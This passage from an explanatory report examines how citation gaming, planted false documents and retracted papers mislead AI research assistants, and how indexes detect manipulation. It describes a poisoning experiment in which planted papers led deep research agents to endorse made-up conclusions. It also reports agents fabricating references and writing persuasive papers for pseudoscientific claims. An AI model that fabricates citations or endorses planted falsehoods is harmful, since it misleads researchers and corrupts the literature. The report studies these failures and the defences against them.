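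Eight human experts did part of the same task and showed no detectable shared preference. But one person did most of that work, and the comparison cannot show whether the experts judged each set on its merits or chose carelessly. The models' preference is also unexplained. They may have learned researchers' citing habits in training, or they may rate core methods as more suitable for a general review. In either case, hiding citation counts makes gaming harder but does not give obscure papers an equal chance.

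### What would a gamer gain most from?

Before the main experiment, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot to estimate how much each signal matters. They showed three small models ten entries with the same title and abstract and different metadata, over 15,000 runs. From the choices they calculated weights that add up to 1:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Authors' median h-index | 0.292 |
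| Authors' highest h-index | 0.187 |
| The paper's citations | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

On these figures, venue matters about 2.6 times as much as citation count. The result may not hold for larger models, since all three in the pilot had 9 billion parameters or fewer. The weights are also only relative, and the effects themselves are small. Together the five signals explained little of the models' choices (a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 means no explanatory power), even though nothing else about the papers differed. Position in the list and chance probably explained much of the rest.

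The main experiment gives some support for the low weight on citations. Among choices that changed after inflation, 72.1% moved to a paper with a better venue, but only 51.4% moved to one with more citations, which is no better than chance. This was a weaker test of citations than of venues, because inflation gave papers elite venues but multiplied their citations by only three to five. An inflated paper with 110 citations could still have far fewer than others on its list.

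*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence that venue matters. It varied journal and institutional prestige separately and found that journal prestige was the dominant signal.

Song and colleagues found that the website hosting a paper can also affect whether a model chooses it. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and papers, and compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. Among the four most common scholarly sites, a model might choose results from one site up to 34 percentage points more often than results from an average site, and results from another up to 26 points less often. For Elsevier's ScienceDirect, the difference ranged from −1 to +18 points, depending on the model.

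Some sites may have had better papers, so the researchers also changed the source label while keeping the title and content the same. Every model chose items more often when they carried a label it preferred. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so newer models won't necessarily be harder to sway.

A respected venue or host may therefore help a gamed paper more than extra citations would, at least once the paper is on the list. It is also harder to get, because the paper usually has to get past an editor, though paper mills may already manage this in cancer research. Copying a trusted source's name could be easier. Khan and colleagues warn that models tend to treat similar-looking names as the same source. None of these experiments tested a label such as "indexed in Scopus", but Song's results make it plausible that one would help.

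Bought citations also have an indirect effect, because spreading them over an author's papers can raise the author's h-index cheaply. The two h-index signals have a combined weight of 0.479, more than the venue. A higher h-index helps only if the tool shows h-indices to the model, which the AI features in Scopus, for example, do not.

### Evidence or bias?

Jinadu and colleagues count every change caused by metadata as bias, because the user asked for the most relevant paper and nothing in the model's answer showed that prestige had affected the choice. That is reasonable if the user wants only relevance, since a famous venue does not make a paper more relevant to a question. But most researchers also want the paper to be sound, which is hard to judge from an abstract. Referees at a selective journal have normally seen the whole paper, so if two abstracts look equally relevant and convincing,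 it makes sense to prefer the paper from the better journal.

Models seem to use some of this knowledge sensibly. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose between papers with equivalent content but different venue names. They chose the paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They also made some odd choices, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

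How much a venue should count depends on how many bad papers get into it. Suppose half of the papers on a question are sound, and that 40% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones appear in respected journals. A paper in a respected journal is then sound with a probability of

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%

If paper mills raise the share of unsound papers that appear in those journals to 30%, the probability that a paper there is sound falls to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%. A model that learned the journals' reputations from older text would still rate their papers as if the probability were 80%.

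Deference is harder to defend when the model has evidence that the less prestigious option is better. Song and colleagues compared pairs of search results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the model chose only one result, it chose the worse one 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, but 2% of the time if the sites were swapped. These are medians across shopping, hotels and papers, so the rates for papers alone may differ.

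A preference is also biased if it relies on a signal that contains no information. Alemohammad and colleagues assigned invented surnames to papers at random and shuffled the years, so neither could justify preferring one paper over another. Together, the surnames and years still explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames.

A model can also count citations twice if a tool has already used them to rank the papers and the model then favours the most-cited ones. This gives extra weight to a measure that, on the British evidence, is only weakly or moderately related to an article's quality.

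## What happens when a false but credible-looking paper reaches an AI-written review?

A bad paper that gets through an AI tool's ranking does little harm if the language model then notices the problem. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by planting false documents where deep research agents could find them and counting how many of the finished reports endorsed the falsehood. A single planted document was often enough to get it endorsed. Retracted papers provide another test, because their faults are already on record. People also write papers with AI help, so unchecked references can get into the indexes that later tools search.

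### Planting a false conclusion

The researchers took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions for testing such agents. For each task, the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro made up one specific false conclusion. The researchers checked the conclusions by hand against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work, and confirmed that all 100 were false.

One task was to explain how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The made-up answer was that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian has a keyword that handles this automatically, improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, and is used by 92% of research groups in the field.

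DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote research papers, news articles, blog posts and social-media posts supporting each conclusion. Their fictitious publishers ranged from high authority ("MIT Quantum Simulation Center") to low (a forum for fans of the software). Only the publisher's name and web address were supposed to change with the level of authority, not the quality of the writing. Five language models with web search examined each document, and the researchers kept it only if all five judged it misleading. After a further manual check, 5,933 documents remained.

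The test covered six configurations, with two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run on three language models. These agents could find the planted documents among real web pages in their search results. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on.

A report counted as endorsing the falsehood only if it presented the false conclusion as its own. Quoting or refuting it did not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human judges on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

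Without planted documents, no report from the six open configurations reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. The share rose to 59.5% with two documents and 61.0% with three, but didn't increase further with a fourth or fifth. Repetition had a larger effect on Gemini, which endorsed the falsehood in 27% of its reports after one document and 54% after three. A paper mill that publishes several versions of the same claim might therefore gain much more with some agents than with others.

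### Authority, form, position and timing

The researchers then varied one feature at a time, using up to three documents per task. Unless the test required otherwise, the documents looked like papers from high-authority publishers. The table gives the share of reports that endorsed the falsehood:

| | Six open configurations (mean) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
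| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |

A source's format mattered more than its authority for the open agents. In all six configurations, papers had the most effect and social-media posts the least. Authority mattered more for Gemini, whose reports rarely endorsed a claim from a low-authority publisher. The fake papers on SSRN showed that both format and authority are easy to imitate.

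The position of the planted documents in the search results made almost no difference. The open agents' reports endorsed the falsehood 66.2% of the time when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last.

The share depended heavily on when the documents appeared. It was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could turn up in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the results of the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that finds a false document early may still come across material that contradicts or displaces it.

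WebThinker's results fit that explanation. It condenses what it reads and edits its report section by section. When the documents appeared in the first search, 27.7% of its reports endorsed the falsehood, compared with 53.3% of DeerFlow's. When they appeared last, WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow (87.7% against 83.3%). People who game the literature can't normally choose when an agent finds their paper, so this result is more useful to agent designers.

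### Getting into the results

A planted document affected a report in two steps. The agent had to retrieve it and then adopt its conclusion. No report endorsed the falsehood unless the agent had retrieved a planted document, so the overall share is a simple product:

share endorsing = share retrieving × share adopting once retrieved

| Agent | Language model | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Overall |
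|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |

When the agents retrieved the false conclusion, they adopted it 51% to 81% of the time. With Intern-S1-Pro, the two agents' overall adoption rates differed by 21 points, and about 17 of those points came from differences in how often they retrieved the documents.

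These findings suggest that gaming matters most for getting a paper into the search results. In a tool that ranks by citations, such as Consensus, bought citations could move a paper high enough for the language model to read it. After that, it may matter little whether the paper is first or tenth. The effect of swapped metadata that Jinadu and colleagues found is consistent with this, because their models had to choose one paper out of ten, while a research agent can use all ten.

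That is an inference from separate findings, and Zhu's experiment did not test it. The researchers manually put the documents within the agents' reach, so the results don't show how often a gamed paper would get there on its own. They also didn't vary citation counts. They used an institution's name to signal authority, which may not have the same effect as a high citation count or h-index. The open agents retrieved only about ten results per search, so the test of position could not show what happens to a paper ranked 300th.

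The planted documents were also unusually well suited to their purpose, because each one answered the user's exact question and used many of the terms an agent would search for. A typical paper-mill product is about whatever topic the mill's template covers, so it would seldom match a question so closely. Many of the false conclusions were also about things that do not exist, so the real literature may contain nothing that directly contradicts them.

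Content that doesn't look like a paper can also mislead research agents. Zhu and colleagues cite separate research showing this with planted user-written content.

### Two defences

The three language models that ran the open agents were among the five that had classified every planted document as misleading. They could detect the falsehoods when asked to check for them, but often missed them during a long research task.

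Zhu and colleagues therefore tried two ways of getting DeerFlow to check. One was an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent ones supported it. The other was a second agent that went through the finished report claim by claim and corrected, qualified or removed what it could not confirm. The table shows the range across the three language models:

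| Defence | Reports endorsing the falsehood |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did slightly worse than either defence alone (62%, compared with 57% and 58%), though with 100 tasks a difference that small could be chance. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, including the planted documents, so it could find the falsehood again and mistake it for confirmation. A checker might do better if it used only sources that outsiders cannot easily add to.

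Real gamed papers could be harder to catch than the test documents. The researchers had kept only documents that five models could identify as misleading with a web search. A search might find nothing that contradicts a made-up clinical trial with an ordinary result.

### Retracted papers

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, AI tools often missed that a paper had been retracted, meaning that its journal had withdrawn it. Retracted papers should be the easiest kind of bad paper for a tool to handle, because somebody has already found the fault and public databases list the retraction.

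Language models working from memory are poor at recognizing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly said that 82% to 88% of these had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles, but a model that always answered "no" would have made none. In an earlier test by Thelwall's team, ChatGPT evaluated 217 articles that were retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

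Searching the literature doesn't necessarily stop an AI tool from citing retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2's ScholarQA (now part of Asta) 17 and Consensus 18. None of the tools mentioned the retractions. Some of the companies have since made changes, so the figures may not describe the current versions.

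*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test between June and September 2025, asking nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. Two questions asked for an overview of the topic or a list of relevant articles, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

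That standard was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. In response to the first two questions, which are closer to ordinary use, Microsoft Copilot included 2 of the 15 papers without a warning, Consensus 6 and SciSpace 8. Ten of the 15 were the most-cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list. A retracted paper can therefore still have a high citation count, and a tool that ranks by citations might favour such papers unless it also checks for retractions.

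A tool can also avoid retracted papers by making up references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned a retraction in about half of its 93 answers. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 of its answers.

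Models may miss retractions partly because nobody gives them the information. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, the collection never mentions the retraction. But in a random sample of 397 retracted papers, the database OpenAlex flagged 392. A tool that uses OpenAlex could therefore remove nearly all of them before its language model reads anything, as Keenious does.

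Gracia also tested whether models use such information when they have it, though with errors in European law rather than retracted papers. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage and chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried a date and a label saying whether it was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. This was an easy test because the label nearly gave away the answer. Nearly all the readings in the study also came from a single AI model, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement.

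A label helps only after someone has caught the paper, and until then a gamed paper looks like any other. Some gamed papers are caught. The retraction notices for about 22% of the papers Gracia matched in peS2o mentioned a paper mill or manipulated peer review.

### How errors could feed back into the literature

An AI tool's choice of papers can affect what later tools find, because researchers may cite those papers, as Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suggested, and indexes then count the citations. Some steps of this loop have better evidence than others:

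| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Papers written with AI contain references that nobody checked | Measured across millions of papers |
| Indexes count references in worthless documents | Measured for Google Scholar, with planted documents |
| Higher counts move a paper up an AI tool's results | Some companies say they rank by citations, but the effect of gaming is unmeasured |
| An agent that finds a false paper repeats its claim | Measured with planted documents |
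| Researchers cite the papers an assistant shows them | Conjecture |

To illustrate the last step with made-up numbers, suppose authors who use the same assistant write 100 papers a year on a narrow topic. The assistant used to show paper B to 10 of these authors, but after someone buys 90 citations for B, it shows B to 50. If one in ten authors who see B cites it, B gains five citations a year from them instead of one. These authors are honest and have no connection to the citation mill, so their citations would remain if an index removed the bought ones.

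The loop doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. In the earlier illustrative scoring formula, going from 99 to 104 citations raises paper B's score by only about 0.002. The honest citations would do more to maintain B's rank than to raise it.

### References to papers that do not exist

The first step has the best evidence, because a reference to a non-existent paper is a clear sign that the citing authors did not check it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, searching for every cited title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some real references always fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline, and attributed the increase since then to made-up references.

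By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were made up, as were 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 made-up references in 2025. Most were scattered, a few per paper, across many papers that otherwise cited real work, so removing a few of the worst papers would not solve the problem.

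Moderators and referees caught only some of the made-up references. The team, which includes arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, also examined nearly 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. Made-up references were more common in these, at 2.2%, but an estimated 78.8% of all made-up references submitted still got through. These figures predate arXiv's 2026 restrictions. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there.

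*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller problem than Zhao and colleagues did, at eight leading AI and computer security venues. In 2025, 1.61% of papers there had at least one invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024. Zhao's team estimated that the share of papers with at least one made-up reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Xu's team confirmed each case by hand, so it probably counted fewer doubtful ones, and the venues it studied are more selective than a preprint server. In its survey of 94 researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

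A reference to a non-existent paper can create a Google Scholar entry for that paper, although it doesn't raise any real paper's citation count. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024. Someone who later checks the reference may find the entry and conclude that the paper exists. The study's method has the same weakness, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. Their totals could therefore miss the made-up references that have spread furthest.

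This kind of error is also one of the easiest to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied web links rather than reference lists, and found that 3% to 13% of the links that models and agents from 2025 cited had probably never existed. When three of the models could use a simple link checker to correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1%. But a checker like this would accept a gamed paper, because the paper exists.

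### Real references and new papers

For gamed papers, the real references in AI-assisted work matter more than the made-up ones, and the evidence about them conflicts. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in papers that also contained made-up ones favoured productive, highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers did. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that language models tend to cite work that is already highly cited.

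But several of Zhao's co-authors had previously worked on *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which found the opposite. It found that authors cited newer and less-cited work, and more books, after they began using language models. Both results can be true. A paper with made-up references probably comes from someone who accepted the model's suggestions without reading them, while most users may treat the suggestions as a starting point and choose for themselves.

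Bought citations could make a paper more attractive to authors who follow a model's preference for much-cited work. If authors cite more widely instead, an obscure paper could be more likely to be cited even if nobody has bought citations for it.

AI agents can also produce new papers that contain such references. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as designs for perpetual motion machines, and told them to run a study and write a paper supporting each one. The agents' average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes. No agent refused outright more than 4% of the time. Depending on the agent, a judge model flagged between 3.9% and 18.0% of the references to outside work as suspected fabrications.

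The best agent scored 27.4% for "resistance". The score starts at 100 and falls according to how well written, persuasive and faithful to the claim the papers are. An agent could therefore lose points for rejecting a claim in a well-written paper, so the score is not the percentage of claims it resisted.

The instructions also explain much of the result. When OpenAI's Codex received a neutral prompt instead of one asking it to support the claim, the share of its papers that rejected or substantially weakened the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The rest still supported it. *PseudoBench* mainly shows that someone who wants a scientific-looking paper for a false claim can get one within minutes, and that an honest user who starts from a false premise may sometimes get one too. The experiment didn't track what happened to the papers afterward, but people have already used documents of similar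 quality on preprint servers to raise citation counts.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, models a related loop, in which AI systems exaggerate the existing bias towards publishing positive results. The model assumes that retrieval multiplies the bias by 1.4, writing by 1.3 and automated evaluation by 1.2:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

With 1.1 for each stage, the total would be 1.33. The calculation shows how modest biases can compound if they all point the same way, but Chauhan based the three numbers loosely on related studies and says they are not measurements of any deployed system. They also cover only one pass, so they can't show how fast the bias would grow as AI-written papers were added to the literature.

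A search of arXiv for work posted since June 2025 found no study that traces how gamed citations led a deployed AI tool to a wrong conclusion. The closest real case involves an invented eye condition called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, mentioned it in blogs and described it in preprints by a fictitious author at a fictitious university. The preprints contained many clues that they were fake, including a statement in one methods section that the entire paper was made up and acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

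Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots suggested the made-up disease, bixonimania, to a user with sore eyes after ruling out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the preprints about it and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more real, but gives no before-and-after measurements. Nobody had inflated a citation count in this case, and the chatbots may have responded to the extra text about the disease rather than to the citation itself.

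## Can gamed metrics be discounted, and should an AI assistant use citation counts at all?

The builder of an AI research assistant can try to detect and discount manufactured citations, or stop using citation counts. Discounting keeps whatever genuine information the counts contain, but every detection method misses some kinds of gaming, and most also flag honest authors.

### Citations concentrated in a few papers

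Removing self-citations is the simplest correction. It cut the h-index of the engineer with the TechRxiv documents from 19 to 13, but it doesn't remove citations from ring partners, coerced authors or citation mills.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at how often a single paper cites the same person. Most papers cite an author once, but a seller who has to deliver 50 citations will want to put many in each paper. The researchers' citation concentration index, or c²-index, is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. They then multiply it by the share of the author's citations that comes from papers citing the author at least n times:

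adjusted c²-index = c²-index × share of citations from those papers

Two hypothetical authors have 200 citations each. The first got 100 of them from ten posted documents that each cited ten of the author's works, and the rest from papers that cited the author once each. The c²-index is 10 and the share is 50% (100 ÷ 200), so the adjusted index is 5. Three papers cite the second author three times each, and 191 cite the author once each. The c²-index is 3 and the share is 4.5% (9 ÷ 200), so the adjusted index is about 0.14.

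In a random sample of 900 Google Scholar authors, very few had a c²-index above 10, and the highest was 25. The five suspicious authors in the study scored between 23 and 45. The researchers also calculated the index for everyone with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued database of over 200 million papers. Some Nobel laureates had a c²-index above 40, because other papers often cite many of their works together. But they had so many other citations that none had an adjusted index above 2. Only 485 scientists scored 5 or more on the adjusted index, including all four whom the researchers had picked because of public scandals.

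Four known cases are a weak test, and the study doesn't establish how many of the other 481 had done anything wrong. The researchers warn that a pioneer whom everyone in a small field cites heavily can also have a high score.

The index also misses citations that are extremely concentrated in very few papers. A commenter on Retraction Watch alleged that one person had received at least 809 citations from six articles in the journal *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, about 135 from each. Six articles cannot produce a c²-index above 6. The index would also miss the five-member ring described earlier, in which eight papers cite each member eight times, giving each a c²-index of 8. If a member had 200 other citations, the share would be 24% and the adjusted index 1.9.

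A careful seller could also keep a customer's score low by citing each customer at most twice per document. But giving a customer 100 citations would then take 50 documents instead of ten, so the measure makes gaming more work even when it doesn't detect it.

### Reciprocity and shared reference lists

Members of a citation ring cite one another, so an index can search for pairs of authors or journals with unusually many citations in both directions. Colleagues in a small field also cite each other often, so the threshold has to depend on the field. A ring can avoid this test by citing in a circle, where A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, so that no two members cite each other. Searching for whole groups that get few citations from outside would find the circle, but it would also find many isolated specialties.

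Citation mills are harder to find this way, because their customers pay with money rather than by citing others. Ibrahim and colleagues instead linked papers in the seller's journal that shared references. Papers containing citations bought by the same customers formed tight clusters. A seller could break up these clusters by varying the mix of customers and works cited in each paper.

The cause of a citation pattern can be disputed even when the pattern is clear. Clarivate withheld the 2025 impact factors of *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* and *Chemical Methodologies* for "citation stacking", its term for journals that cite each other at an unusually high rate. The head of the company that publishes *Chemical Methodologies* told Retraction Watch (2025) that 17% of the citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* went to his company's journal. He attributed this to overlapping research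 and denied any ties to *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* or its publisher, Wiley. Wiley said its own investigation had found no integrity issues, and it appealed.

### Sudden jumps and vanished documents

Bought citations tend to arrive together, so Ibrahim and colleagues began by filtering for authors whose citations had jumped tenfold in one year. But many of the authors they found may have published something important, and a tool that discounted every sudden rise would penalise important new papers, which a review particularly needs. The filter can also miss large purchases, since an author with 100 citations a year could buy 800 more without reaching a tenfold increase.

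An index could also check whether the citing documents still exist. Of the articles citing the five suspicious authors, 32% had disappeared from their host servers, but Google Scholar still counted their citations. The preprint server Authorea deleted the researchers' own ChatGPT papers after two weeks, and those citations also remained. Since legitimate documents can disappear too, for example when a university closes an old website, a missing file is a reason to stop counting its citations but not evidence of manipulation.

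### References that are not in the paper

Sneaked references, which exist only in an article's registered metadata, leave firmer evidence than the other methods. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, investigated a journal after someone noticed that an article published in April 2024 already had 237 citations in July. They could not find those citations in the citing articles. They then compared the journal's PDFs with the reference lists it had registered with Crossref and found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records, about 29 per record, all citing the same journal.

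The article that gained the most had at least 6,059 sneaked citations. OpenAlex, which many AI research assistants search, listed about 1,800 citations for the article, so its count included at least some of the sneaked ones.

The team compared three methods of finding such references automatically:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compares the number of registered references with the number extracted from the PDF | Extraction software skips some references, so the method overcounted by 7% |
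| Last reference | Finds the PDF's last reference in the registered list and treats everything after it as sneaked | Assumes that the additions come at the end |
| Full text | Searches the article's text for each registered reference | Fails if the publisher registered only identifiers, or if a page header interrupts a reference |

The last two methods gave totals within 1% of each other. But all three would count a bought citation that appears in the printed reference list. To catch those, software would also have to check whether the article's text mentions each reference, because papers with bought citations often list references that their text never mentions.

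### Who benefits is not always who cheated

Besançon and colleagues state that there is no reason to hold the most boosted article's authors responsible. The sneaked references benefited the journal, and the authors may not have known about them. Likewise, the publisher MDPI told Retraction Watch that one of its journals lost its 2025 impact factor because of articles published before MDPI took it over.

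An AI tool can discount a suspicious citation without deciding who arranged it. If the tool is wrong, a paper ranks slightly lower than it should, whereas a false accusation can end a career. The tool can therefore act on weaker evidence than an employer should. Discounting particular citations also does less harm than penalising everything an author has written, which would affect honest co-authors.

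When Clarivate selected its Highly Cited Researchers for 2025, it ignored papers written by anyone it had excluded the year before over integrity concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*. The excluded researchers' co-authors presumably lost credit for those papers too.

### What the index owners do

Since 2008, Clarivate has withheld impact factors from journals with anomalous citation patterns. It did this to 33 journals in 2020, 10 in 2021, 3 in 2022, 4 in 2023, 17 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Retraction Watch (2024) attributes part of the 2024 increase to the 7,200 journals that Clarivate had just added to its report. Of the 2025 cases, 16 were for self-citation and four for citation stacking. The 2026 edition covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026), so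 Clarivate withheld impact factors from about one in 2,800 that year.

Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) describes suppression as a response to distorted numbers, and Wiley pointed out that it involves no accusation of wrongdoing. Suppression removes a journal's metrics but does not in itself remove its articles, so their references can still raise other papers' citation counts.

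Clarivate can also put a journal "on hold", meaning Web of Science stops adding its new papers while editors re-evaluate it. The re-evaluation usually takes about six weeks, according to Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection*. Clarivate then drops about 85% of these journals, and their publishers normally have to wait two years before reapplying. In the most serious cases, Clarivate may remove old papers too.

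Some of these decisions follow outside investigations. In March 2026, Clarivate put a group of surgery journals on hold a week after Retraction Watch reported that one of them required authors to cite certain reporting guidelines. A publisher can also get a hold lifted, as Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* describes.

It is unclear whether an AI tool could use holds as a warning. Clarivate says in its article that its public journal list marks them. But the editor-in-chief of Web of Science told *China Science Daily* in July 2026 that Clarivate publicly names only the journals it has dropped, to protect authors in the 15% of held journals that clear themselves.

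Since 2025, Clarivate has also left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor, so far with little effect. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* says that such citations made up about 20,000 of the 4.6 million in the previous year's calculations, or 0.4%. Excluding them changed the impact factors of about 1% of journals. The policy may not cover all such citations, since Erfanmanesh, a Canadian policy analyst, writes that it applies only to those made after the retraction date.

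Retracted papers make up only 0.04% of Web of Science, partly because retractions usually take years. In cancer research, Barnett's team flagged a far larger share of papers as resembling paper-mill products. Even if many of those were flagged wrongly, waiting for retractions would probably leave most gamed papers in the count.

### Checking highly cited scientists

The list of Highly Cited Researchers shows how much checking a citation ranking can require. Clarivate selects candidates by citations, then looks for excessive self-citation, citation rings, implausibly many papers and past misconduct. According to Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list*, the company excluded about 300 people, or 4.5% of candidates, in 2021 and 2,045, or 23%, in 2024. Clarivate extended its checks during those years, so the increase does not measure the growth of fraud.

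Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers in 2023 and restored it in 2025, after finding a way to screen the papers first. *Highly Cited Researchers* (Clarivate, 2026) explains that mathematicians cite relatively little and work on many separate topics, so a small network of colleagues can push its own papers to the top. An AI tool that ranks papers by citations has the same weakness on any narrow question.

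Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret to make gaming harder. That is reasonable for a prize, but less so for a research tool, whose users need to know why it chose a paper.

Baas (2025) linked the Retraction Watch database to lists of the most-cited 2% of scientists in each subfield. Of the 217,097 scientists on the career-long list, 7,083 (3.3%) had at least one retracted paper. On the list for 2023 alone, 8,747 of 223,152 (4.0%) did. These counts exclude retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault. Scientists with retractions had published more papers than the others on the lists and cited themselves more.

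These figures show that a high citation count doesn't guarantee sound work, and a tool that displays an author's h-index could easily display retractions beside it. They don't show that highly cited scientists are less reliable than their colleagues, because someone with 500 papers has more chances of a retraction than someone with 20, and a retraction can follow an honest mistake.

### Keep the counts, but clean them

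Supporters of citation counts can point out that a tool has to put a thousand papers in some order, and that citations contain information that a paper's text does not. In the British assessment, citations and expert scores had a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the field. If quality and citations both follow bell curves, a standard formula converts a correlation r into the chance that the more-cited of two random papers is also the better one:

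chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Correlation | Chance that the more-cited paper is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The real figures may be somewhat higher, because the assessment covered a narrow range of quality. A small advantage helps when a tool must pick 20 papers out of a thousand, because it improves the average quality of the selection, but it is a poor reason to believe one paper over another when they disagree. The British experts scored originality and significance as well as rigour, and they did not repeat any experiments, so even a perfect correlation with their scores would not show which findings are true.

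A tool can clean citation counts without identifying cheats. For example, it could split a single citation among all the works a paper cites by the same author. A document that cites ten works by one person would give each a tenth of a citation, so ten such documents would add one citation to each work instead of ten. The calculation needs only reference lists and author names, though it would also reduce a genuine pioneer's credit somewhat. A cap like the one Keenious used would limit the effect of any remaining gaming.

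However, cleaning citation counts cannot remove the biases in honest citations. An older paper that reports an effect may still have more citations than the newer one that refutes it, as Tay pointed out, even if nobody bought citations for either.

### Search only curated indexes

A curated index keeps out most documents like those credited to Larry the cat, and its owner can drop a journal whose quality declines. For the five suspicious authors in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, Scopus left out nearly all of the citations that Google Scholar listed in their peak year. Restricting a search to a curated index requires no statistical test and no judgement about any individual.

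But Scopus also left out more than 40% of the citations to the matched authors, who had shown no such irregularities. A search limited to journal articles would miss Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture and much recent work in fields such as AI.

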